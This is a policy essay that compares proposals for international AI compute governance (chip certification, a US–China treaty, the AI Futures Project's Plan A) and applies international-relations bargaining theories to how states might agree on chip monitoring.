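Belfield's scheme offers access to chips as a reward for accepting rules. It has four institutions, which could grow up gradually over years or decades:

- National regulators would oversee the largest training runs, using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that rises over time.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would bring national rules into line and check that governments apply them.
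- A Secure Chips Agreement would allow states to import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.
- The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together in one joint project.

The chip agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which combines limits on the spread of nuclear weapons with access to peaceful nuclear technology. A country that wanted chips would first pass laws for its own AI developers. The agency would examine how well the laws worked and issue a certificate, and exporting countries would then permit sales. A government could treat its companies the same way, by refusing large numbers of chips to any developer that rejected oversight. To stop smuggling, the parties would start with a registry, add random audits and later build controls into the chips.

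The threat is credible because the AI supply chain has so few suppliers. Belfield notes that many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers, while the controlled goods on the nuclear suppliers' list have between 6 and 59 each.

States that export chips gain the most from this design, because they decide who gets the chips and give up little in return. For an importer, the certificate matters more than the threshold, because a country that never trains anything near 10²⁶ FLOP might still need an approved regulator before it could buy advanced chips to run other people's models. A follower that made its own chips could ignore the penalty, but it would lose any benefits the agency distributed.

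Belfield gives the agency a second task of promoting research and sharing access and benefits, which makes the scheme more attractive to countries that only import. Companies would pay for compliance, which he expects to cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. The joint project would be much more expensive, since frontier training in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Belfield argues that it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by a single company or country.

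China might see the joint project differently. In Belfield's sequence, the allies first run a pilot, then scale it up and absorb the remaining projects, and only then make agreements with adversaries. By that point the allies could have most of the chips and the strongest models, which would leave China with a worse alternative to a deal than if talks had begun at the start. Some Chinese officials would surely conclude that this was the purpose of the sequence.

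### A slower race with public research

Plan A is the main proposal in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas without a deal AI systems would have fully taken over AI research in 2030.

*Avoiding AI-caused ruin requires a US–China agreement*, an article in the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, sets out the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China agree to pause new models, while existing ones stay in use. Most other countries join a consortium by 2030. Developers may then improve AI until 2035, but only to the level of top human experts. From 2035 to 2039 the limit stays the same while researchers work on training AI that is reliably honest and follows human intentions. In 2040 the consortium begins to relax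 the rules.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, likens the chip rules to those for addictive medicines. Chip factories, buyers and data centres register with their governments and accept inspections, and a buyer needs permission to resell. Data centres that train models publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs and must be able to prove what code they are running. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time. The blogger guesses that all this would add a few percent to the price of chips, though he says he doesn't know.

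The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips through audited data centres, or "whitesites". The remaining 1.5% of today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips is about 300,000. If each matched an H100 and someone could run them all together at 40% utilisation, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours and 10²⁷ in about three months. The total stock will be larger by 2029, so the same percentage would leave more chips untracked.

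Whether this is acceptable depends on what the legal projects are doing. The researchers behind the draft treaty insist that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total. That makes sense for a treaty that holds legal training at a fixed level, since a secret project could overtake the legal ones. In Plan A the legal projects keep improving until 2035, and a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would have trouble keeping up. It would have a better chance after 2035, when the legal projects stop improving. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their estimates remain quite uncertain.

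Other states receive more under this plan than under the other two. All AI research becomes public, which allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. The plan also spreads computing power and robot production to third countries so that no state or company has a monopoly. In 2035 the US government pays each citizen about $1 million a year out of income from AI and robots. That figure depends on the economy growing by around 100% a year, far beyond anything on record, so it's a weak basis for promising anyone a share.

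Today's leading companies lose the most, because their research secrets become public. China gains a great deal of knowledge and equal power to halt chips. Smaller states get chips and knowledge, but under the halting rule as Astral Codex Ten describes it, either superpower could switch those chips off. *AI 2040* calls the resulting balance "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that each side can destroy the other's computing power if the other tries to break away.

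A leader who believed that the race would probably end in disaster could accept the plan's terms out of self-interest, so Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* is a little unfair to compare the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside self-interest. The timetable may be a more serious problem. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will happen in 2027. If so, a deal in 2029 would come too late. On the same day, the group proposed verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute, which it called a promising first step.

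### The three proposals compared

| | Draft treaty | Belfield | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | US–China council acts by consensus; each member has a veto | International agency certifies national regulation | US–China deal, then a wider consortium; either superpower can halt chips |
| Access to chips | Parties only; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites | Imports only for states with certified regulation | Registered buyers and audited data centres |
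| Cost | Council members pay the budget; developers lose large training runs | Companies pay for compliance; allies and companies fund a joint project | Chip prices rise by perhaps a few percent; leading companies lose their research secrets |
| Benefit sharing | Security and access to permitted AI | Agency promotes research, access and shared benefits | Public research; computing power and robot production for third countries |

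The draft treaty and Plan A both give China equal standing with the United States. Belfield's scheme gives the leading country and its allies more control because it relies on the chip-exporting countries. The draft treaty offers the least to a country that wants to develop its own AI, so it depends more on fear of superintelligence or sanctions to attract members.

### A high and a low threshold

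In an imaginary example with three states, the leader has a million H100-equivalents and trains its largest model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The follower has a tenth as many chips and uses a tenth as much compute for its largest model. The third, a small state, has one cluster of 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at the draft treaty's prices. It trains a model for its own language with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which takes a little over three weeks at 40% utilisation.

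Under the high threshold, the agreement bans training above 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors visit only sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The low threshold follows the draft treaty, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval above 10²² FLOP and has inspectors check clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Both versions exempt existing models. The leader and follower keep their chips in large data centres.

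| State | Under the high threshold | Under the low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Restrained and inspected | Restrained and inspected |
| Follower | Inspected, with room to double its largest run | Restrained and inspected |
| Small state | Neither restrained nor inspected | Inspected; may train only with American and Chinese approval |

Under the high threshold, the follower can train a new model with 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take its 100,000 chips about 290 days. The leader can keep its old model but can't train another as large, so its advantage in training compute falls from tenfold to fivefold. The low threshold preserves the tenfold advantage, because the follower can't train a new model close to the size of the leader's. A leader that cared only about staying ahead might therefore prefer the low threshold, even though its new training runs would have to be 5,000 times smaller.

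The small state's 5 × 10²² FLOP model poses no danger to anyone, but the low threshold still puts its only cluster under foreign inspection. The state could not avoid inspection by dividing the chips among four buildings, because the draft treaty forbids splitting clusters to evade the rule. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the council lowered the ban to match, the limit would fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years, and the small state's model would be illegal to train. The draft treaty restricts research partly to prevent this. Under Belfield's rising threshold, the small state could train freely as long as it kept the certificate it needs to import chips.

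## How do powerful states get the rules they prefer?

A strong state can sometimes get weaker states to accept terms as unfavourable as the draft treaty's low threshold without threatening them. It can settle a technical choice before the weaker states join the talks, or start an agreement without them and wait for them to join. Several political scientists think strong states need more consent than this suggests, and often give up part of their advantage to get it.

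### What strong states could and couldn't do alone

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, took up the problem in a 1991 article on global communications. As Keohane (2010) recounts in *Stephen Krasner*, Krasner complained that much of the research on regimes at the time neglected distributional conflict. That research held that states miss agreements that would help them all because they can't see what the others are doing, and that regimes help by providing this information. Krasner didn't dispute this logic.

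Krasner looked at four areas, and in two of them strong states did what they wanted. Western radio stations broadcast into countries whose governments objected. The United States photographed other countries from satellites (remote sensing) without asking their consent. Governments disagreed about what the rules should be, the strong ones needed little from the weak ones, and no regime emerged.

Even a strong state needs cooperation to use radio frequencies and telephone networks, because two transmitters on the same frequency drown each other out and an international call needs equipment at both ends. States agreed on rules in both areas, at first with little conflict. Then new technology shifted power and interests. Developing countries objected to the practice of giving a frequency to whichever country applied first, because rich countries had usually applied already. In 1988 they won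 a plan that reserved at least one satellite position for every country. In telecommunications, the United States opened its own market to competition and pressed others to follow, which undermined rules that suited national telephone monopolies. Krasner concluded that relative power explained the results better than the search for mutual gains did.

Only some parts of compute monitoring require other states' cooperation. A state with good satellites can look for foreign data centres without permission, so on Krasner's account it has little reason to accept rules about what it may photograph. But even the strongest state has to bargain over network taps and visiting inspectors, because these need the host's cooperation, just as allocating radio frequencies required cooperation between states.

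### A game with two good outcomes

The follower from the earlier example prefers inspections, and the leader prefers reports from the chips. If they choose different methods, neither can check the other and both get nothing. In each pair below, the follower's payoff comes first and the leader's second.

| | Leader uses inspections | Leader uses chip reports |
|---|---|---|
| Follower uses inspections | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
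| Follower uses chip reports | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. According to MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes*, such a game has two equilibria in which each player sticks to one choice, and each player prefers a different equilibrium. The two states only have to settle on a method, because neither gains by cheating afterward: a state that abandoned the shared method alone would see its payoff fall to 0.

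Agreeing on a method can be hard. The game also has an equilibrium in which both states choose partly at random. Each state picks its own favourite two times out of three, so they choose the same method only four times in nine and average 1.33 points each. Either state would do better if both agreed on the method it likes less, which would give it 2 points.

Krasner described three ways in which a strong state can use its power in such a game. One is to move first. If the leader's firms build reporting into every chip they sell before talks begin, the follower can accept reports and get 2 or insist on inspections and get 0. The advantage comes from committing early, so the follower could gain it too. If the follower had already persuaded most countries to hire inspectors and write inspections into law, the leader would face the same choice in reverse. The commitment has to be visible and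 hard to undo, because everyone knows that a government that merely announces its favourite method can change its mind the next day.

Powerful states can also decide who takes part in the negotiations. Countries that import all their chips might side with the follower on inspections, so the leader would rather limit the talks to a few chip-producing states and invite the importers once the text is finished. Krasner's satellite case is more extreme because the strong state did not need any other state to take part.

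A strong state can also change the payoffs. For example, the leader could impose sanctions worth 5 points whenever the follower chooses inspections. The follower would then get −1 from inspections if the leader matched and −5 if it didn't, so reports would be better for it in either case. A 3-point penalty might not be enough, because a follower that expected the leader to use inspections would still get 1 from choosing them and 0 from choosing reports. Sanctions usually hurt the sender too. The leader could instead pay the follower one point to accept reports, which would leave each of them with 3.

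### Starting without the others

The follower in this game gains even when the other side gets the rules it prefers, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the world*, described a harsher possibility, in which a state joins a regime voluntarily and is still worse off than before the regime existed. This happens when others have go-it-alone power, meaning that they can create a regime that benefits them without that state. Once they decide to do so, the state can no longer choose the old status quo.

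Take two states, A and B. A is considering a club whose members trade with one another on special terms.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo, no club | 2 | 2 |
| A's club without B | 3 | 0 |
| B joins on A's terms | 4 | 1 |

A will start the club whatever B does, because 3 is better than 2. Once the club exists, B will join, because it gets 1 by joining and 0 by staying out. B is then a point worse off than under the status quo, but nobody forced it to sign, and an outsider who saw only the signature would probably conclude that B had gained. The combined payoff still rises from 4 to 5. A is in a stronger position than a state making a threat, because A doesn't have to act against its own interests and would start the club even if B couldn't hear about it.

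Gruber's main example in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) is the European Monetary System. Launched in 1979, it kept its members' exchange rates, which had previously floated, within agreed limits. Gruber argues that Italy and the United Kingdom joined only because France and Germany could create the system by themselves. The Italian and British governments would have preferred everyone's rates to keep floating, but that was no longer possible once France and Germany went ahead, so they joined to avoid being left behind.

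The British case complicates this story. Britain stayed out of the exchange-rate mechanism, the part of the system that fixed rates, from 1979 until 1990, so it could bear exclusion for more than a decade. Aspinwall, who compared the French, Italian and British decisions of 1978–79, thinks that neither economic circumstances nor interests can explain them. In his account, the decision depended on where those in power sat between left and right, and on how each constitution shared power among them. Governments of the centre joined. If he is right, two states with the same payoffs in the table could make different choices, and a leading state that counts on everyone to join may wait a long time.

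Gruber's other case is NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The United States already had an agreement with Canada. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), Gruber claims that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked the three-way arrangement but joined without being bullied. In *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, Cameron also describes Canada as reluctant, because its politicians expected neither large economic benefits nor more influence, but he describes Mexico as seeking economic gains.

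It was also Mexico that asked for the negotiations, which seems to count against Gruber's theory. He could answer that Mexico asked because the earlier US–Canadian deal had given a competitor better access to the American market. Whether Mexico fits the theory depends on whether its leaders would have undone both deals if they could. Some might well not have wanted to, because they also wanted a treaty to lock in their own market reforms. Canada fits the theory better, while Mexico may or may not fit it.

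Gruber (2004) argues more broadly, in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, that the participants with the most influence over a regime are those who are least unhappy without one and those who can remove the status quo as an option. In the earlier ten-point example, the outside options gave the leader the first kind of influence. Go-it-alone power adds to that influence by making the follower's outside option worse.

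### Does this power work for AI?

A club that restricts chip sales, such as the one in Belfield's scheme, could have payoffs like those in the table. A coalition of chip exporters would benefit from the club even if B refused to join, because it could track members' chips and reduce smuggling. The coalition would lose B's orders, but B would lose access to the chips, and a country that can't make its own and has no other supplier would probably accept monitoring it dislikes.

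B's other choice is to find or build another source of chips. If that raised its payoff outside the club from 0 to 1.5, B would turn down A's terms, and A would have to offer more. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Rosecrance praises Gruber for explaining why states join institutions when balance-of-power theory predicts they would resist, but disagrees about why such resistance has declined. Resistance may not have declined much in AI. Export controls give the excluded state a motive to build a chip industry, and how quickly it can do so limits how long A's power lasts.

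The bargaining changes if the agreement is to stop training larger models. If A and its allies stop while B continues, B's models still endanger A, and B may also take the lead. A's club without B might then be worth 1 to A instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it gets from the status quo, so A would no longer start the club without B. B knows this, so it can refuse A's terms and keep its 2 points. To get B to sign, A must offer it at least 2. If the agreement is still worth 5 in total and the two can divide the points freely, A can get at most 3.

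A loses this power well before B becomes that dangerous. A values its own club only one point more than the status quo, so if B's unmonitored training lowers A's payoff by more than one point, A should keep the status quo. A government with a strong bargaining position when it sells chips can therefore have a weak one when it asks for restraint.

The two kinds of agreement may also support each other. If exclusion kept B's supply of chips small enough, B's training would pose so little danger that A could stop alone. But a club that denied B chips might convince B that A was trying to win the race rather than end it, which would make B less willing to discuss restraint. The draft treaty relies on the first effect and adds sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of the outsider's project. Those measures lower B's payoff outside the club, but against a nuclear-armed state they could do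 A more harm than good.

Go-it-alone power depends largely on which states are left outside the agreement. The United States couldn't safely stop alone while China continued, but the two together could stop without most other countries. By the shares given earlier, all other countries combined have only about 18% of the world's AI compute, although some of them could pool their chips. So a US–Chinese agreement could have go-it-alone power over France or Brazil even though neither superpower has it over the other. The draft treaty's two-member council would create this arrangement. A smaller state might reasonably prefer the status quo to that council and still end up joining.

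### One standard or two

Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that effective international regulation depends mainly on agreement among the great powers. He defines these economically, as the governments with the largest internal markets, which in his cases were the United States and the European Union. A foreign company that wants to sell in a large market has to meet its rules, and governments elsewhere often find it cheaper to adopt those rules than to keep their own.

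If the great powers agree with each other but smaller states object, Drezner expects a club standard, in which the great powers write the rules among themselves and use access to their markets to get other states to adopt them. Rich countries did roughly this with rules against money laundering. If the great powers disagree, each tries to recruit allies for its own version, and the result is rival standards. Genetically modified food is the usual example, with permissive American rules and cautious European ones. If the great powers disagree and smaller states want something different from all of them, governments may sign a common text that nobody enforces, which Drezner calls a sham standard.

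The American and Chinese governments matter most for compute. If they agreed on one monitoring system, most states would have trouble buying chips outside it. If they didn't, a non-aligned country might buy American chips that report to an American server and Chinese chips that report to a Chinese one, and neither side could check the whole stock. While rival food standards mostly cost exporters money, rival monitoring systems would defeat part of the purpose of monitoring, because each superpower would know least about the chips that worried it most. Drezner's theory gives a good reason to expect rival systems at present, but the greater harm they would do should also give both governments a stronger motive to avoid them than they had with food.

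Domestic organisation matters as well as market size. In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe argue that influence in the organisations that write technical standards for products, such as the International Organization for Standardization, comes from having good information early and presenting a single position. European countries had centralised systems in which companies settled their differences at home and then spoke together abroad, while American standard-setting was split among many competing bodies. European companies more often got what they wanted, despite the size of the American economy, and companies that got involved late had to pay to redesign their products.

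Their work suggests watching the technical details of chip monitoring as well as the treaties. Somebody has to decide what a chip logs, how it signs its location and which tests show that a seal is intact. Companies that have built to one specification will lobby against changing it. Nvidia's location service, described earlier, gives the United States a head start, and a registry built on American serial numbers and export records would add to it. The European Union has some similar influence over compute thresholds, since its figure of 10²⁵ FLOP is already law and other governments could copy it.

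The comparison with product standards has limits. A pump manufacturer loses money if it must adopt a foreign standard, but it doesn't expect anyone to use the standard to spy on it. A government that does expect this may give up a lot to avoid a rival's specification. Mattli and Büthe's argument could also favor China. If its ministries and chip companies settled on one method quickly while American companies promoted several, China might have more influence over an international specification than its 10% of compute would suggest.

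### Why a strong state might need consent

Robert Keohane did much of the research that Krasner criticised. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) asks why so many regimes exist if conflict is the rule among states. He answers that regimes provide things governments want and can't easily get by themselves. They make negotiation easier, supply information about what others are doing, and make broken promises more visible. In *After Hegemony*, he argues that regimes therefore help states cooperate even without a dominant power to organise them. A regime may also outlast the power that founded it, because keeping one is easier than building another.

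This argument applies well to compute monitoring because the purpose of monitoring is to produce information. The United States can keep chips out of a country, but its power alone can't show what an undeclared data centre is training, and satellites miss the smaller sites. It therefore needs information that the weaker state holds. A strong state may also want to be monitored. Keohane points out that governments sometimes want to provide reliable information about themselves to make their promises more credible. A leading state that isn't secretly building superintelligence can't convincingly prove it without some outside check.

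Keohane and Krasner disagree less than their reputations suggest. Krasner conceded that his argument was logically consistent with Keohane's, and Keohane accepts that power influences who gets what. Keohane describes Krasner's disagreement as one about emphasis. *Integrating theories of international regimes*, by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, also looks for ways to combine the theories. A simple combination could work for compute monitoring, in which shared gains help explain why two rivals would monitor each other at all and power helps explain whose method they use. But this combination fails if the terms become so lopsided that one side no longer gains, as happened to B.

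Keohane also argues against rule by the strong on the grounds that control without authority is expensive, drawing on a distinction from Krasner's own later work. Control is the ability to force an outcome, while authority exists when those who follow a rule also accept the ruler's right to make it. Keohane's examples range from Roman rule around the Black Sea to the Soviet Union. A monitoring regime would need honest declarations, working sensors and staff who answer questions. A resentful member could sign everything and then deliver each report late, and the leader would have to spend more on inspectors to get the same assurance.

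In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), Oran Young argues that real negotiators seldom know where the Pareto frontier is and spend much of their time finding out. Krasner's and Gruber's games instead assume that each state knows every agreement on offer and what it would get from each. Negotiators also face what Young calls a veil of uncertainty. Nobody can predict what position a government will be in over the decades a rule is meant to last, so each government has some reason to ask for terms it could live with in any position. Young therefore expects negotiators to seek a package that everyone can accept, and to succeed more often when the terms seem fair.

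In the matching game, chip reports give 4 to whichever state is ahead and 2 to whichever is behind, while inspections do the reverse. If each state thought it had an equal chance of being ahead when the rules mattered, both methods would be worth 3 to each state, and they could choose the more reliable one. If the present leader were 80% sure of staying ahead, reports would be worth 3.6 to it (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2) and inspections 2.4. It would still prefer reports, but by 1.2 points instead of the 2 points it would if it were certain of staying ahead.

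It is debatable how uncertain the parties are. Nobody knows what an AI system far more capable than people would do for the country that built it, or which verification methods will work in ten years. But the distribution of chips is fairly well known, and governments can see which side a chip-based rule would help next year. So Young's argument is stronger for rules that would apply after a major change in AI than for rules about the current stock of hardware. Uncertainty can also make a cautious government refuse any long commitment, so it may delay an agreement as easily as it makes one fair.

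In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argues that strong states have a selfish reason to be generous to weaker ones. He compares the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The victor knows that its advantage will shrink, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. Instead of taking as much as possible, it can offer to limit its own freedom through institutions that give others a say. In return, they accept its leadership, and the institutions protect its interests after its power has declined. *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) applies this reasoning to the order that the United States built after 1945, in which it led but also worked through rules and alliances.

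The club example can show when generous terms are better for A. Suppose the points are earned each year, and B's new chip industry allows it to leave after four years and restore the status quo. On harsh terms, A gets 4 points a year for four years and then 2 a year for six, or 28 over a decade. If A offers terms of (3, 2) from the start, B has nothing to gain by leaving and A gets 30. The result depends on how soon B can leave. If B needs five years, the two strategies give A the same total, and if it needs six, harsh terms give A 32. A government that cared more about the next election than about the decade's total would choose harsh terms in all these cases.

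Under Ikenberry's approach, the United States would open its own laboratories to inspectors, or give up the ability to switch off other countries' chips, while it was still ahead. The offer would have to be hard to take back. A president's promise is weak because a successor can drop it, but hardware that needs several governments' approval before it can shut down a foreign data centre would be much harder to reverse. The main doubt is whether the theory applies to rivals. The American institutions of the 1940s tied together countries that mostly wanted American protection, which China does not want. President Trump's public opposition to international regulation also does not signal self-restraint.

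### Which results would count against each view

| Account | Expectation for compute monitoring | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Krasner | Both sides accept monitoring, mostly by the stronger side's preferred method | A much weaker follower gets its own method without giving anything in return |
| Gruber | A supplier club forms first; importers join but wish it had never started | Importers stay out at great cost, or join and prefer the club to the old status quo |
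| Drezner | A US–Chinese agreement spreads to others; without one, two systems compete | A regime that works worldwide without one of the two |
| Mattli and Büthe | Early specifications from well-organised countries survive into later agreements | Negotiators discard those specifications easily and start again |
| Keohane | States monitor where they lack information about each other, and continue after the leader weakens | States that want assurance refuse cheap checks that protect their secrets |
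| Young | Terms look balanced, especially where future winners are hard to predict | Lopsided terms last even though nobody knew who would benefit |
| Ikenberry | The leader accepts limits on itself while still ahead, and others stay in return | The leader keeps a free hand and others remain loyal anyway |

Some results would fit several rows. If American location checks became a condition of buying chips everywhere, that would be consistent with Krasner, Gruber, and Mattli and Büthe. Separating Krasner's view from Gruber's would require knowing whether importers could buy the chips before, and on what terms. A country that used to buy the same chips without being tracked is worse off but joined anyway, as Gruber would expect. Krasner's view better fits a country that the United States had previously refused to supply, since it has gained even if it would have preferred a different method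 of tracking.

Generous terms are also difficult to interpret. The European Monetary System let its members adjust their exchange rates periodically. In his 2003 working paper, *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, Gruber explains this flexibility as a way for the founders to keep unhappy members from attacking the regime later, since those members can hope to soften the terms. The founders may even be thinking of their own successors, who might dislike the terms they inherit. Ikenberry would see the same flexibility as a strong state limiting itself to win consent. A compute agreement with a review every two years would fit either explanation, but what happened at the reviews would be better evidence. If weaker members repeatedly asked for changes and got only small ones, Gruber's explanation would be more convincing. Ikenberry's would be more convincing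 if the leader gave up something it could have kept, such as a veto over other countries' training runs.

Power-based predictions have failed before, including one of Krasner's own. In 1976 he proposed that world trade would be most open when a dominant state was on the rise. Keohane notes that, in the article, this prediction held in only three of the six periods Krasner examined. Krasner later compared power and regimes to two tectonic plates. A new regime fits the distribution of power at its founding, then changes little as power shifts, until the strain causes a sudden break. He also allowed that a regime can change its members' interests and capabilities, and so alter the distribution of power. A rule that let a follower buy chips in return for inspections could do this by strengthening the follower on the leader's own terms.

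## Why can bargaining fail when every side would gain from a deal?

The accounts above mostly explain whose terms prevail once states agree, but rivals often fail to agree at all, even when several possible deals would leave both better off. One reason is distributional conflict, in which a side holds out for better terms and delays the benefits for everyone. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with identifying this problem. Talks can also fail because power is about to shift, or because the inspections needed to make a deal trustworthy would put one side at risk.

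### Holding out for the better deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in nearly every attempt at cooperation, states first bargain over which agreement to have and then have to enforce it. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask, as the debate between Krasner and Keohane did, whether disagreement over terms or fear of cheating is the main problem.

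When states care a lot about later years, a deal is easier to enforce but harder to reach. The threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating, but each state also expects to live with the terms for a long time, so it has more reason to wait for the other to give in.

A simplified version of Fearon's model uses the matching game between the leader and the follower, with the payoffs now earned every year. A state gets H = 4 points a year if both adopt the method it prefers and L = 2 if both adopt the other one. Until they agree, each loses c = 1 point a year to the race. Both discount future points at a rate r, so at r = 10% a point is worth about a tenth less if it arrives a year later. Either state can end the wait by accepting the method the other prefers.

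Winning is worth an extra H − L points every year, and the present value of that stream is (H − L)/r. Waiting costs L + c a year: the points the state would have had from the worse deal, plus what it loses to the race. If the other side were very likely to give in soon, nobody would concede, and if it were very unlikely to, both would concede at once. The two forces balance when

rate of conceding × (H − L)/r = L + c

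rate of conceding = r(L + c)/(H − L)

At r = 10%, each state concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 a year, or a little over a 1% chance each month. Either state can end the wait by conceding, so it lasts 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.15) ≈ 3.3 years on average.

Enforcement works the other way. Suppose a state that cheats gets 10 points a year until the other side finds out, after which cooperation ends for good and each loses 1 point a year. For the state with the worse deal, cheating doesn't pay as long as

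r × detection time ≤ ln[(10 + c)/(10 − L)] = ln(11/8) ≈ 0.32

| | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of winning | 20 points | 6.7 points |
| Rate at which each state concedes | 0.15 a year | 0.45 a year |
| Average wait for an agreement | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Slowest detection that still deters cheating | 3.2 years | 1.1 years |

The more patient pair of states can tolerate inspectors who take three times as long to find a violation, but it also takes three times as long to sign. The wait is so wasteful that, at r = 10%, a state that holds out gets 20 points on average, the same as if it had conceded on the first day.

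In Fearon's own model, the two states can have different delay costs and they divide a fixed total, so a deal worth z to one is worth 1 − z to the other. The second state concedes at the rate r(y + c₁)/(x − y), where x and y are the first state's payoffs from its better and worse deals and c₁ is its delay cost. This rate has the same form as the simplified one. The formula doesn't apply to the game's outcomes in which one side gives in immediately.

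In a second version, each state knows how much it loses from delay but not how much the other loses. A state that loses little can wait longer, and it proves this by waiting. In Fearon's example, each state loses between 1 and 2 points for each year of delay, and winning is worth 1 extra point a year. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 1.5 points a year gives in after about 4 years, while one that loses 1.1 holds out for 17. As Krasner would expect, the stronger state gets its way, but both may bear losses for years first.

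The most restrictive assumption is that there are only two possible deals. Two governments could find something in between, such as chip reports at some sites and inspectors at others. Fearon acknowledges this, and notes that models in which the sides can propose any deal usually predict immediate agreement when each side knows what the other would accept. When they don't know, long standoffs can still happen. Domestic politics can also make compromise hard, since a leader may have to win over several ministries before making each new offer.

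Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and American governments argued that nobody could enforce disarmament without them. Fearon thinks this obstacle mattered less than the American belief that the United States could outlast the Soviet Union. In a June 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, by contrast, argues that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could have reached. If so, there was no deal that both sides wanted. The memo fits Fearon's reading better, because Dulles was weighing a longer arms race against better terms later, but it shows the thinking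 of only one official.

Serious arms control talks began once monitoring became easier. Each superpower could detect the other's nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made the 1963 test ban feasible. Satellites later made missile limits feasible in SALT I, the talks that ended in 1972. The two sides then argued mainly over which missiles to count and how many each could have. According to Fearon, the US military often complained about monitoring when it really disliked the terms.

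States rarely bargain seriously over deals they expect to be unenforceable, so scholars mostly study negotiations where enforcement looked manageable. When enforcement doesn't look manageable, Fearon expects governments to discuss how to improve monitoring, sign vague statements, or not talk at all. American and Chinese dealings over AI look much like this so far, which suggests that enforcement is still the first obstacle to a compute agreement. However, a government that was just waiting for better terms might behave the same way.

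Fearon doesn't systematically test the claim that patience causes delay, because leaders' patience is hard to measure. Instead, he compares types of dispute. Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands, where they would expect any settlement to last, while central banks quickly agree on short interventions in currency markets. The comparison is suggestive, but the two types of dispute differ in many other ways.

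A compute agreement might have to last for decades, which makes better terms worth waiting for. But the race could do far more harm than the example assumes. If each state expected to lose 10 points a year instead of 1, each would concede at a rate of 0.6 a year at r = 10%, and the average wait would fall from 3.3 years to ten months. Fear of AI can therefore speed up an agreement if both governments share it.

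### Deadlines and short agreements

A deadline shortens the wait for concessions if missing it would end the talks. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the key concessions came just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. The administration hadn't asked Congress for an extension, so the other governments believed time was running out. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let the American deadline pass three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies.

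A deadline puts more pressure on the side that would lose more if the talks failed. If a deal would split 10 points equally, but without one the leader can get 4 points and the follower only 1, failure would leave the follower 4 points worse off and the leader 1. The follower might therefore refuse to set a date, or ask for one just before an election in the leader's country, when the leader's government badly wants a success.

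When more than two states are negotiating and one holds out, the others can threaten to go ahead without it. Fearon cites France and Germany, which raised the prospect of their own free trade area when Britain stalled European talks in the 1980s. This threat relies on the go-it-alone power that Gruber described, so it would do little to hurry either AI superpower.

States can also lower the stakes by signing for a short period. If the deal in the simplified example lasted two years, winning would be worth about 3.6 points instead of 20 at r = 10%. Each state would then concede at a rate of 3 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.83 a year, and the average wait would be about seven months. But the states would face a similar wait every time the deal expired.

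Precedent could shorten those later waits. Fearon expects states that bargain repeatedly within a regime to settle on principles that carry over between rounds. But if both states expect the first deal to become the model for later ones, winning it is again worth much more than 3.6 points, and they may fight as hard over an interim agreement as over a permanent one. They would also have to decide whether the old terms stay in force during renewal talks. If they do, the state that benefits from them has no reason to hurry.

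Fearon finds that states also agree sooner when the gains from cooperating will soon disappear. That could apply to AI if, as Gan argues, the time available to respond to a breakout is shrinking.

### Promises that a rising state can't keep

Two states that would both accept a compromise may still fail to agree if one of them will soon be much stronger. Fighting destroys resources, so there should be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to war. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that states may fail to settle on one partly because nobody can force them to keep their promises. A rising state can promise to respect today's terms, but it will be able to demand better ones later, so the declining state may decide to fight while it is still strong.

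A shift in power doesn't always make bargaining fail. In the ten-point example, the follower's new chip industry changed the terms, but an agreement was still possible.

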